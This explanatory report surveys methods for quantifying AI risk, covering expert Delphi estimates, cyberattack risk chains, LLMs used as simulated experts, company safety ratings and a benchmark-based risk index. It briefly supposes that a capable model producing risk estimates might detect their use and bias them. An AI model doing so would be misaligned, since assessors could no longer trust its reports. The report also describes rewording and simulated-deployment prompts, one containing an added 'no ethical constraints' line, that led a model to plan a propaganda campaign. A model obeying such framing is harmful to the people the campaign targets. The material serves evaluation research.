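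The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the experts saw charts of the group's answers along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own. 214 of them completed all three rounds. They answered once for "business as usual", with no extra measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are the averages for the five risks with the highest mean severity:

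| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more. Adding these figures wouldn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one event could count under several headings and the experts didn't estimate the overlap.

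Harm counts as "catastrophic" if it causes a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so the scale equates one death with $100,000 at that level. The severe level starts at 100 casualties or $100 million, which equates one casualty with $1 million. A 12% chance of catastrophe from environmental harm may therefore be mostly a forecast of financial loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent across areas, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. After a pilot, they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that each year. As a result, a $50 billion loss doesn't fall into any level.

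Some questions were still ambiguous after three rounds. One expert asked whether harm meant all the damage an AI system does or only the damage beyond what would happen without it. The example was a formula for kidney function that makes some patients less likely to get a transplant, where the alternative might be an expensive test that their insurance doesn't cover.

### How far the experts agreed

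The panel also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. It judged AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on general-purpose AI developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than a set share matched it exactly (60% in their methods section, 50% in the supplement). They found consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3.

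Part of that gap comes from the rule. Because 5 is the top of the scale, the median can be 5 only if more than half the answers are 5, while a median of 3 doesn't require that many answers to be 3. These figures describe only final answers, so they don't show how much the rounds changed anyone's mind.

There was no consensus threshold for severity, and the experts disagreed most about how probable catastrophe was. They disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, including dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which are near the top of the table. The intervals in the table show the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the disagreement among experts. The average can be quite stable even if half the panel says 2% and the other half says 40%. When all 272 experts picked the three risks that worried them most, the leading choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%.

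Saeri and colleagues name two limitations that probably raised the panel's estimates. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and the panel consisted of risk specialists, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths, so comparing these estimates with the panel's does not show precisely how much the panel may have overestimated the risk. The panel was also 68% male, and 79% of its members were from Europe or North America. Its percentages are best read as a summary of what its members believed in late 2025.

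### Splitting a harm into steps

An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at 21% has to think about attackers, defences and damage all at once. A quantitative risk model asks about them separately. It describes one way in which the harm could happen as a chain of steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … × harm per success

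*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain of steps in which criminals send targeted emails to staff at a large American company, install malicious software (malware), and then steal data or money. Professional forecasters had estimated that criminals without help from AI had a 25% chance of succeeding at the malware step. The other numbers in this version are made up for illustration.

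| Part of the chain | Value |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups that try this | 10 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 |
| The email gets them in | 20% |
| They create and install working malware | 25% |
| They reach their objective | 40% |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million |

There are 50 attempts a year, and each has a 2% chance of success (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40). That makes one successful attack a year on average, and $5 million in expected damage.

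Murray and colleagues ran a two-hour online workshop, using the IDEA protocol, to find out how AI changes the malware step. They took five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking tasks. The easiest of these had taken the fastest human team 7 minutes, and the hardest had taken 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that were the hardest task their AI model could reliably solve. They had 7.5 minutes to read and answer, 5 to discuss and 2.5 to revise.

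The workshop put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. In the example chain, that would mean 1.2 to 1.4 successful attacks a year with the early models and 1.6 to 2.6 with the stronger one. The relative increase is more dependable than the totals. If AI affects only the malware step, raising its success rate from 25% to 30% means a fifth more attacks, whatever the other numbers are. If AI also writes better emails or attracts more criminals, the increase is larger.

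For the hardest puzzle, the experts' final answers were 70%, 70% and 75% in one discussion group, and 38% and 38% in the other. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The second group thought the puzzles were tidy and isolated, whereas developing real malware means handling many connected problems at once. The average of 58% hides this disagreement, and harder puzzles of the same kind would not resolve it. Murray and colleagues suggest uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a realistic task with AI than without it.

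The workshop also shows why convergence between experts' estimates can mislead. On the fourth puzzle, one expert in the first group moved from 40% to 55% after talking with colleagues who were at 55% and 60%. In the other group, where everyone was near 33%, the same person might well have moved down. The results for the later puzzles include only five experts' answers. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

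### Carrying uncertainty through the chain

The example chain used single numbers, but experts give ranges. Suppose they are 90% confident that each of the three probabilities is between half and double the value in the table. Using the three low ends gives about 0.1 successful attacks a year, and using the three high ends gives 8. Both extremes are unlikely, since three separate estimates will rarely all be wrong in the same direction.

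A Monte Carlo simulation allows for this by drawing one value from each range, multiplying the values, and repeating the process thousands of times. If errors of half and double are equally likely, about 90% of the results fall between 0.3 and 3.3 attacks a year.

That narrower range is justified only if the errors are independent. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues say this assumption is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at hiding it, so an expert who underestimates one step is likely to underestimate the other. If the three errors always moved together, the range would go back to 0.1 to 8. A modeller can add the connections between quantities, but someone has to estimate each one, and five quantities have ten possible pairs, while ten quantities have forty-five.

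Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, developed a fuller method that handles part of the problem. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so an expert's pessimism carries through the whole chain. Otherwise the method mostly treats the steps as independent. The team first chooses scenarios from the possible combinations of attacker, target and method (560 for cyberattacks). It then estimates each chain without AI, and again with AI at about five levels of ability, using benchmark tasks as in the earlier workshop. One chain can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

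To test whether an expert reviewer would notice bad numbers, the team altered three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model and rewrote the reasons to match. The reviewer knew that some values might be false. For one step, the team had raised the estimate from 50% to 85%, and he proposed 60%. He called another altered figure "a little high" and disputed the third. All three comments pointed towards the original values. This is mildly encouraging, but the test involved only one forewarned reviewer, and his agreement with the team does not show that the original numbers were right.

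### Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI

A model of a few chosen attacks can miss a danger that nobody thought to include. In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI, a method intended to search for hazards more systematically. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the assessor works through a list of the system's capabilities, subject knowledge and affordances (what it has access to and can act on), and the parts of society it could affect. Both competence and incompetence can be hazards. A homework chatbot could manipulate a pupil if it is good at persuasion, or suggest a dangerous experiment if it is bad at chemistry. The assessor traces paths forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible.

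The method then places each harmful scenario on two scales. Severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood consists of wide bands of odds. A ten-level risk matrix combines the two, and a report card collects the results. For the likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a short chain:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

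Suppose the capability certainly exists, the chance that someone misuses it is 1 in 30, and the chance that misuse leads to harm is 1 in 100. Multiplying these gives 1 in 3,000. If that is wrong by up to a factor of two, the true figure is between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 1,500, which is still within a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Wide bands suit estimates this rough, but they produce the range compression that Cox found in risk matrices. A scenario at 1 in 9,000 gets the same likelihood level as one at 1 in 1,100. The formula also fits deliberate misuse better than accidents such as the bad chemistry advice. Murray and colleagues object that the systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, which seems a fair worry for a small team.

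### Language models as simulated experts

Few people understand both AI and a field such as malware or virology, and their time is expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores using language models in their place. The reasoning is that models trained on a vast technical literature may give useful probabilities if they receive the same evidence as a human panel. They are also cheap enough to use for far more questions.

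Murray and colleagues used a language model to make estimates for their cyberattack models. They first had it analyse a benchmark task and describe what else an AI system that could solve the task would probably be able to do. They then asked for a range, a best estimate, a check for overconfidence and a written rationale. The instructions told the language model that it had been overconfident in the past. They repeated the process, had it answer as five invented characters, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and averaged the answers.

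The estimates rose with the difficulty of the task and changed in sensible ways with the attackers' skill and the companies' defences. When the team swapped one benchmark for another that measured similar abilities, the estimated effect of AI changed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The simulated panel's estimates were also close to those of one of two groups of human experts. On one full risk model, however, the panel's estimate of how much an AI system that had mastered Cybench would help attackers was considerably lower than the human experts' estimate.

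None of these checks shows that the estimates are accurate. If two human groups differ by more than 30 points, as they did on the hardest puzzle, a simulated panel that matches one group contradicts the other, and nobody knows which is right. Language models learn from what experts write, so they may agree with experts because they repeat the same mistakes. The opinions of five characters played by one language model are not independent, so averaging them can reduce random variation but won't remove errors that come from the shared training.

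Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the systems producing the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. A more capable model might detect how its answers will be used and bias them. They don't rule out simulated experts, since human experts are so scarce, but they call for human oversight and checks against real outcomes. Until those checks are done, simulated panels are more useful for finding steps that need human attention than for supplying the final number.

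### Numbers for events that have never happened

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

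Critics say such estimates give false precision, because a decimal point suggests knowledge that nobody has. Ten years without such an epidemic would barely help distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%, because the chance of such a decade is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher. Jackson and colleagues warn that a more detailed model can make matters worse by giving "a false sense of accuracy" when its inputs are poorly grounded. In some models, plausible changes to the inputs alter the conclusion.

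Murray and colleagues reply that verbal forecasts are harder to correct than numerical ones. If a risk model predicts ten times more damage and yearly losses stay flat, someone has to explain the mismatch, but a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is consistent with almost any outcome. Nuclear engineers had a similar argument over the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large attempt to estimate the chance of a reactor catastrophe from chains of smaller failures. The US nuclear regulator partly rejected the study's findings four years later. But critics could point to particular assumptions and data in it, and engineers kept and improved the method.

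The reply holds for an estimate that comes with its range, its reasons and the conditions that would change it. The epidemic forecast has such a condition, because a test can show whether a language model matches the virologists. The reply is much weaker for a bare "12%" on a website, which a reader can't examine any more easily than "high".

Researchers can also test single steps of a risk model long before a catastrophe. An uplift study could measure how much an AI system helps novices with one part of an attack, and Murray and colleagues want to publish their predictions before such studies begin. One of their risk models already predicts a substantial rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI systems master a second hacking benchmark, BountyBench, and they expect security companies to notice the rise. A correct prediction would support that part of the risk model, but not its estimate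 of total damage.

Incomplete coverage is harder to fix. A model counts only the risk from the attacks it includes, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models give only a lower bound on the total risk. That can be enough to decide which safeguard to fund first, but not to declare a system safe. The modelled attack chains also describe a single point in time, while attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. As more criminals use AI, it will become harder to find recent attacks without it to use as a baseline.

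Jackson and colleagues recommend updating a model when its evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable AI system, as well as on fixed dates. They also expect the field to need several risk models with different assumptions. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ by a factor of ten while the same safeguard ranks first in both. That shared ranking may matter more to someone with a limited budget than either damage estimate.

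## Ratings built on company documents

Outsiders rarely see how an AI company handles risk from day to day, so several organisations rate companies on the safety policies, test reports and statements they publish. Some also send the companies a questionnaire. Two of these ratings, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and SaferAI's scores for safety policies, use some of the same material. The institute asks experts to weigh the evidence as they see fit, while SaferAI gives every criterion a fixed weight.

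### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff chose them mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard on 11 April 2026, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. They then collected evidence on 37 criteria, called indicators, in six domains.

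| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmark results; serious incidents; military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's policy identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
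| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure; protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models; incident reporting; positions on regulation |

A safety framework is a company's policy for finding and controlling severe risks from its most advanced models.

The evidence goes up to 3 June 2026. Most of it comes from public documents, benchmark results and news reports. The staff also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters they seldom make public, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

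The staff arranged all this in grading sheets, which list the facts about each company under each indicator. The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies often follow draft laws and government standards, whereas American ones publish voluntary policies. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, used the sheets to give each company a letter grade in each domain. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise.

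The sheets describe absolute standards for the grades, so reviewers weren't supposed to grade companies relative to one another. But the criteria within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mostly on a company's legal structure and another mostly on how it has treated whistleblowers. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

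The institute publishes the grading sheets, the survey replies, the averages and some unattributed comments, but keeps individual grades confidential. Readers can therefore see the evidence given to the reviewers and the average grades, but not how any reviewer used that evidence to reach a grade.

### What the panel concluded

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
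|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
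| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Every company did badly on existential safety. Reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy", but graded them above the rest because they had done more relevant research and supported outside researchers more. In risk assessment, no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

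The overall score weights the six domains equally, although information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. A B+ for openness can therefore offset a D+ for existential safety. If the institute scored each company by its worst domain instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie for first with a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would fail.

The steps between letter grades on the institute's scale are also uneven. Raising an F to a D- adds 0.7 points, while raising a D- to a D adds only 0.3. A reviewer who is reluctant to give an F can therefore raise a weak company's average quite a lot.

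### From a score to a letter

According to the report, the letters follow the American grade-point scale, on which a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- than to a C+, but the scorecard lists Anthropic with a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the paragraph just above it.

The report gives no rounding rule, but all nine letters in the scorecard are consistent with rounding down, so that a company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches. Rounding to the nearest letter would change six of them. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-.

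The domain letters also suggest that the institute rounds down. Z.ai's six letters are worth 3.4 points in total, but its overall score of 0.88 means that the underlying domain scores add up to about 5.3. Rounding each score to the nearest letter could lower the total by at most 1.5 points, so the institute can't have done that for all six.

Two of the report's headline findings depend on this choice: that no company scored above a C+, and that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If scores were rounded to the nearest letter grade, Anthropic would be above a C+ and only Mistral would fail.

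The scorecard also gives OpenAI a downward arrow to show that it has fallen since the previous edition. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+, so a drop of 0.03 lowered its grade to a C. A single reviewer could cause a change that small. If four people graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B- instead of a C, its overall score would have stayed above 2.3. Readers are unlikely to guess this from the arrow, and press coverage such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

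A one-line rounding rule in the report would settle whether OpenAI has a C or a C+. If the rule is to round down, the C+ in the text is a mistake. The rule would also resolve a conflict with the index's web page, where the Future of Life Institute describes a scale of five letters without pluses or minuses. It would not show whether OpenAI had become less careful since December. The text also wrongly gives the highest grade for existential safety as a C-, when the highest in the scorecard is a D+.

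### How SaferAI scores a policy

SaferAI, the non-profit behind the cyberattack models described earlier, rates only the safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers score twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

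Each criterion has a checklist and seven possible scores. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%, with 100% reserved for a commitment that could hardly be better. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the four dimensions and a colleague scored the other, then two more researchers checked every score for consistency. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published the score, quotations from the framework, their reasons and suggestions for improvement.

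Because the weights are public too, anyone can rebuild a result. This is how Anthropic got 26% for risk identification:

| Part of risk identification | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying known risks | 40% | 37.5% | 15.0 |
| Looking for unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Modelling how risks lead to harm | 40% | 28.5% | 11.4 |
| Total | 100% | | 26.4 |

The 37.5% is the average of 50% for covering the main risks in the research literature and 25% for explaining why the framework leaves others out. The 28.5% is a weighted average of 25% for publishing risk models (weight 40%), about 21% for the method behind them (weight 40%) and 50% for having outsiders check them (weight 20%).

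Anthropic scored 21%, 41% and 49% on the other three dimensions, for an overall score of 34%. OpenAI came second with 33%, and G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%. SaferAI's researchers disclose in a footnote that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The median company got 18%, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would get 54%.

Anthropic's lead comes from governance, where it beat OpenAI by 14 points. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would be first. SaferAI's researchers chose the weights within each dimension using their own judgment of what matters for managing risk, and they offer no evidence that governance should count for exactly a quarter of the total. But a reader who disagrees can recalculate the scores with a different weight.

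Scores can change even when the weights are fixed. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a set of SaferAI's results posted by the institute, gives Meta 33% for risk identification, compared with 23% in the later paper. The main components have the same weights in both, so most of the drop must come from the scores. Meta fell from 90% to 50% for publishing its risk models, from 75% to 50% for defining its method, and from 50% to 25% for outside validation. SaferAI rescored companies that revised their frameworks and then reviewed the others for consistency, so either Meta's policy or the researchers' reading of it may have changed. A similar drop in one of the institute's grades would be much harder to trace.

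### Two ratings of the same frameworks

The Future of Life Institute adopted SaferAI's four dimensions as indicators in its safety frameworks domain and used SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel assigned the grades. Five companies appear in both ratings.

| Company | Panel's grade for its framework | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
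| Meta | C- | 21% |
| xAI | D | 16% |

The order is the same except that Google DeepMind and Meta, which SaferAI scores one point apart, change places. This is some reassurance that the panel's discretion didn't produce an odd ranking, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the panel used SaferAI's questions and much of its evidence.

The frameworks look respectable with a B- but very poor with a score of 34%. SaferAI's researchers call their criteria an aspirational benchmark, and they expected low scores in a field with far less practice than aviation.

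The raters also read different documents. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, which moved away from pausing unilaterally. The institute's panel could take the new version into account, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still gave Anthropic the highest grade. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, after the scores in the table, so its current figures may differ.

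They also treat missing documents differently. Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for their frameworks even though neither has published one, because they gave both companies some credit for having safety teams and signing general commitments. SaferAI's paper leaves out companies without a published framework, which would score zero on everything on its scale.

### Discretion or fixed weights

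Discretion lets an expert react to facts that a checklist would miss. Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper, but the panel marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it.

Nobody outside the panel can tell how much the agreement counted. Meta can't work out how dropping the agreement would affect its grade, and a reader who thinks it should count for more can't recalculate the grade. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping grades consistent across reviewers and domains.

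Fifteen researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had earlier scored companies against 42 safety practices that the British government described in 2023. They put the results in an open spreadsheet, which can be an easy way to let readers change a score and recalculate the company totals.

In 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed grading safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, but did not grade any company. SaferAI's researchers object that a broad criterion such as robustness does not specify which practices would satisfy it. The objection is fair, but a broad criterion is also harder to satisfy by adding one sentence to a company's policy.

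Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index leaves scorers the least room for judgment. It consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators of what a developer discloses, and each "yes" earns one point. Scorers don't give partial credit, but somebody still has to choose the indicators and decide what counts as a "yes". The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the 2025 edition also introduced new indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean that the same companies became that much more secretive.

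For a published rating, fixed weights seem the better starting point, mainly because readers can dispute them. A panel could still depart from the weighted result if it had a good reason and wrote it down. The institute could also make its ratings easier to dispute without changing its method, by publishing each reviewer's domain grades without names. With only seven reviewers, readers might guess who gave which grade, but publishing only the highest and lowest grades would still show how far the panel disagreed.

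### Whether promises measure risk

The main objection to all these ratings is that they measure what companies disclose and promise, which may have little to do with how much harm their products cause. The maker of the homework chatbot could publish an excellent policy on self-harm even if the chatbot never notices when a pupil hints at it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

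In a 2022 research paper, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming, in which people attack a model to discover unexpected problems. But its framework doesn't commit the company to doing this before release, so SaferAI gave it 0% for looking for unknown risks. A score of 50% there would have raised Anthropic's overall risk identification score from 26% to 36%.

SaferAI's researchers defend the score of zero. Their first edition, in 2024, counted research papers and other documents, but an old paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned, and large companies publish more papers than small ones. A framework, by contrast, formally commits a company to keep doing something. The researchers accept that a company may do more in private than it promises, but say their criteria cover practices that a company should document so that outsiders can hold it to them. They also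 accept that a company may do less than it promises. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report.

This answers the objection only if the rating claims to measure accountability. SaferAI's researchers write that their method checks whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good. A company can therefore score well for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. The researchers' suggestion that better frameworks could make AI substantially safer rests on an explicit assumption that better frameworks go together with lower risk.

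The Future of Life Institute rates companies on more than their promises. Its current harms domain includes benchmark results and a record of serious incidents. xAI failed that domain after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images, including of minors. The institute also used investigative journalism to find practices that companies hadn't disclosed. But it concedes that it can't verify companies' claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and finds it difficult to tell whether a company is doing little or just not disclosing what it does.

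Some of its indicators make that harder. Answering the survey is an indicator, and the answers also serve as evidence for other indicators, so a company that doesn't reply can lose credit twice. xAI had replied to earlier surveys but not to this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The Grok reports probably account for part of the fall, but the published grades don't show how much came from the missing survey. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could reject that policy position and still test its chatbots thoroughly.

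The law may bring companies' practice closer to their promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which makes a firm commitment more costly to break. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to word their commitments vaguely. SaferAI's scale counters this by giving vague commitments lower scores, though companies may care less about losing a few percentage points than about risking a fine.

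Researchers could test the objection by checking whether companies with higher scores keep more of their promises. SaferAI's researchers suggest using model reports, case studies and interviews for this. Such a study would have few strong commitments to follow up, because only twelve frameworks have been published and the median score is 18%.

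## Ratings built on tests

Testers can check a chatbot by sending it messages and scoring the replies, rather than relying on the company's promises. Automated tests cover many models, mostly with short, standard requests. Human testers cover fewer products but can hold long conversations and try a product's settings. In both cases somebody chooses the messages, decides which replies count as failures and converts the failures into a grade.

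### From one test item to a grade

The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard released by EuroSafeAI in September 2026, grades 18 models on four risks from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people; and loss of human control over a model. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues describe the grading method in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026). They took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and sent each model several versions of every item.

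One item asks for an AI system that would spread propaganda against feminist movements. These are the versions:

| Version | What changes | Counts towards the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | No |
| Paraphrase | The wording | Yes |
| Register | A formal request becomes casual, or the reverse | Yes |
| Reframing | The request becomes, for example, a request for a list of steps | Yes |
| Reconsideration | After the model replies, the user asks whether it is sure | Yes |
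| Simulated deployment | The model gets a job, background documents and pressure to finish the task | Yes |

The team used another language model, chosen partly because it rarely refuses, to write the paraphrases, changes of register and simulated deployments. For the propaganda item, the simulated deployment presented the tested model as a communications system advising a government's consultant. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused the original request but began planning the campaign in this setting. However, the writing model had also added a line saying that the system works without ethical constraints, although the team had told it to leave out rules of conduct. Some of the change in behaviour may be due to that line rather than the realistic setting.

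The original version doesn't count because public test items can end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. A model may then refuse a harmful request it has seen before but comply with a new one. In practice, every model's average on the reworded versions was within 3.5 points of its average on the originals, and a few models did slightly better on the reworded ones. Either contamination had little effect on these scores, or rewording isn't enough to expose it.

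When a benchmark has correct answers or a fixed rule, a program scores the replies. Otherwise two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, apply the benchmark's rubric separately. To check the judges, two people scored a sample of 96 replies without seeing the judges' scores. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.82 between the two people, and 0.78 and 0.79 between the judges and the people. Agreement was lower for manipulation, at 0.66 and 0.71. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to score 12 of the replies.

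This is decent evidence that the judges are about as consistent as people on these rubrics. RAND, an American research organisation, got more mixed results when it tested LLM judges. Their average errors ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points, and the best judge did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts. The index also has a possible conflict of interest, since Anthropic and OpenAI made the judges and have the two highest grades. Emmerson and colleagues break down their agreement figures by risk but not by developer, so a reader can't check whether the judges are biased towards their makers' models.

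### Average and worst-case scores

The dashboard turns the replies into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is safest, and can calculate it in two ways. The average view gives half the weight to the four reworded versions together and half to the simulated deployment. The worst-case view takes the lowest score for each item and averages those. If Llama 4 Maverick had refused all four reworded propaganda requests and complied only in the deployment, that item would score 50 in the average view and 0 in the worst-case view. The dashboard then assigns each score one of fifteen grades, from F- to A+.

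All 18 models scored lower under the worst-case rule, by 14 to 37 points. These five show how much the fall varies:

| Model | Reworded versions | Simulated deployment | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 | 29.5 |
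| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |

Gemma and Llama have the same average, but their worst-case scores are more than 14 points apart. In the simulated deployments, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 points lower than on the reworded versions, while both Claude models scored about 6 points higher.

Part of the fall comes from how the worst-case score is calculated. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each version of an item and its failures are random, it averages 90 but passes all five versions of only 59% of items (0.9⁵), so its worst-case score is 59. Adding more versions would lower that score further without any change in the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 averages about 90 but has a worst-case score of 73, which suggests that its failures cluster on particular items.

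Whether a rating should use a model's worst test result or its average depends on who is using the model. Someone who wants help with a weapon can keep rewording a request until one version works, so the worst result is closer to the actual risk. A pupil who asks a question once gets something closer to the average.

Both rules depend on the rewritten items still testing the same harm as the originals. One person compared 96 rewrites with their originals and judged that 80 (83%) met this condition. For manipulation, only half of the paraphrases and half of the changes of register passed. Failures matter more in the worst-case view, where a single rewrite that has become a harsher test can set the score for the whole item.

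### How much each benchmark counts

The published scores show that each risk score is the plain average of its benchmark scores and that the overall score is the plain average of the four risk scores. The benchmarks therefore have very unequal weights in the overall score, because some risks have many benchmarks and one has only one.

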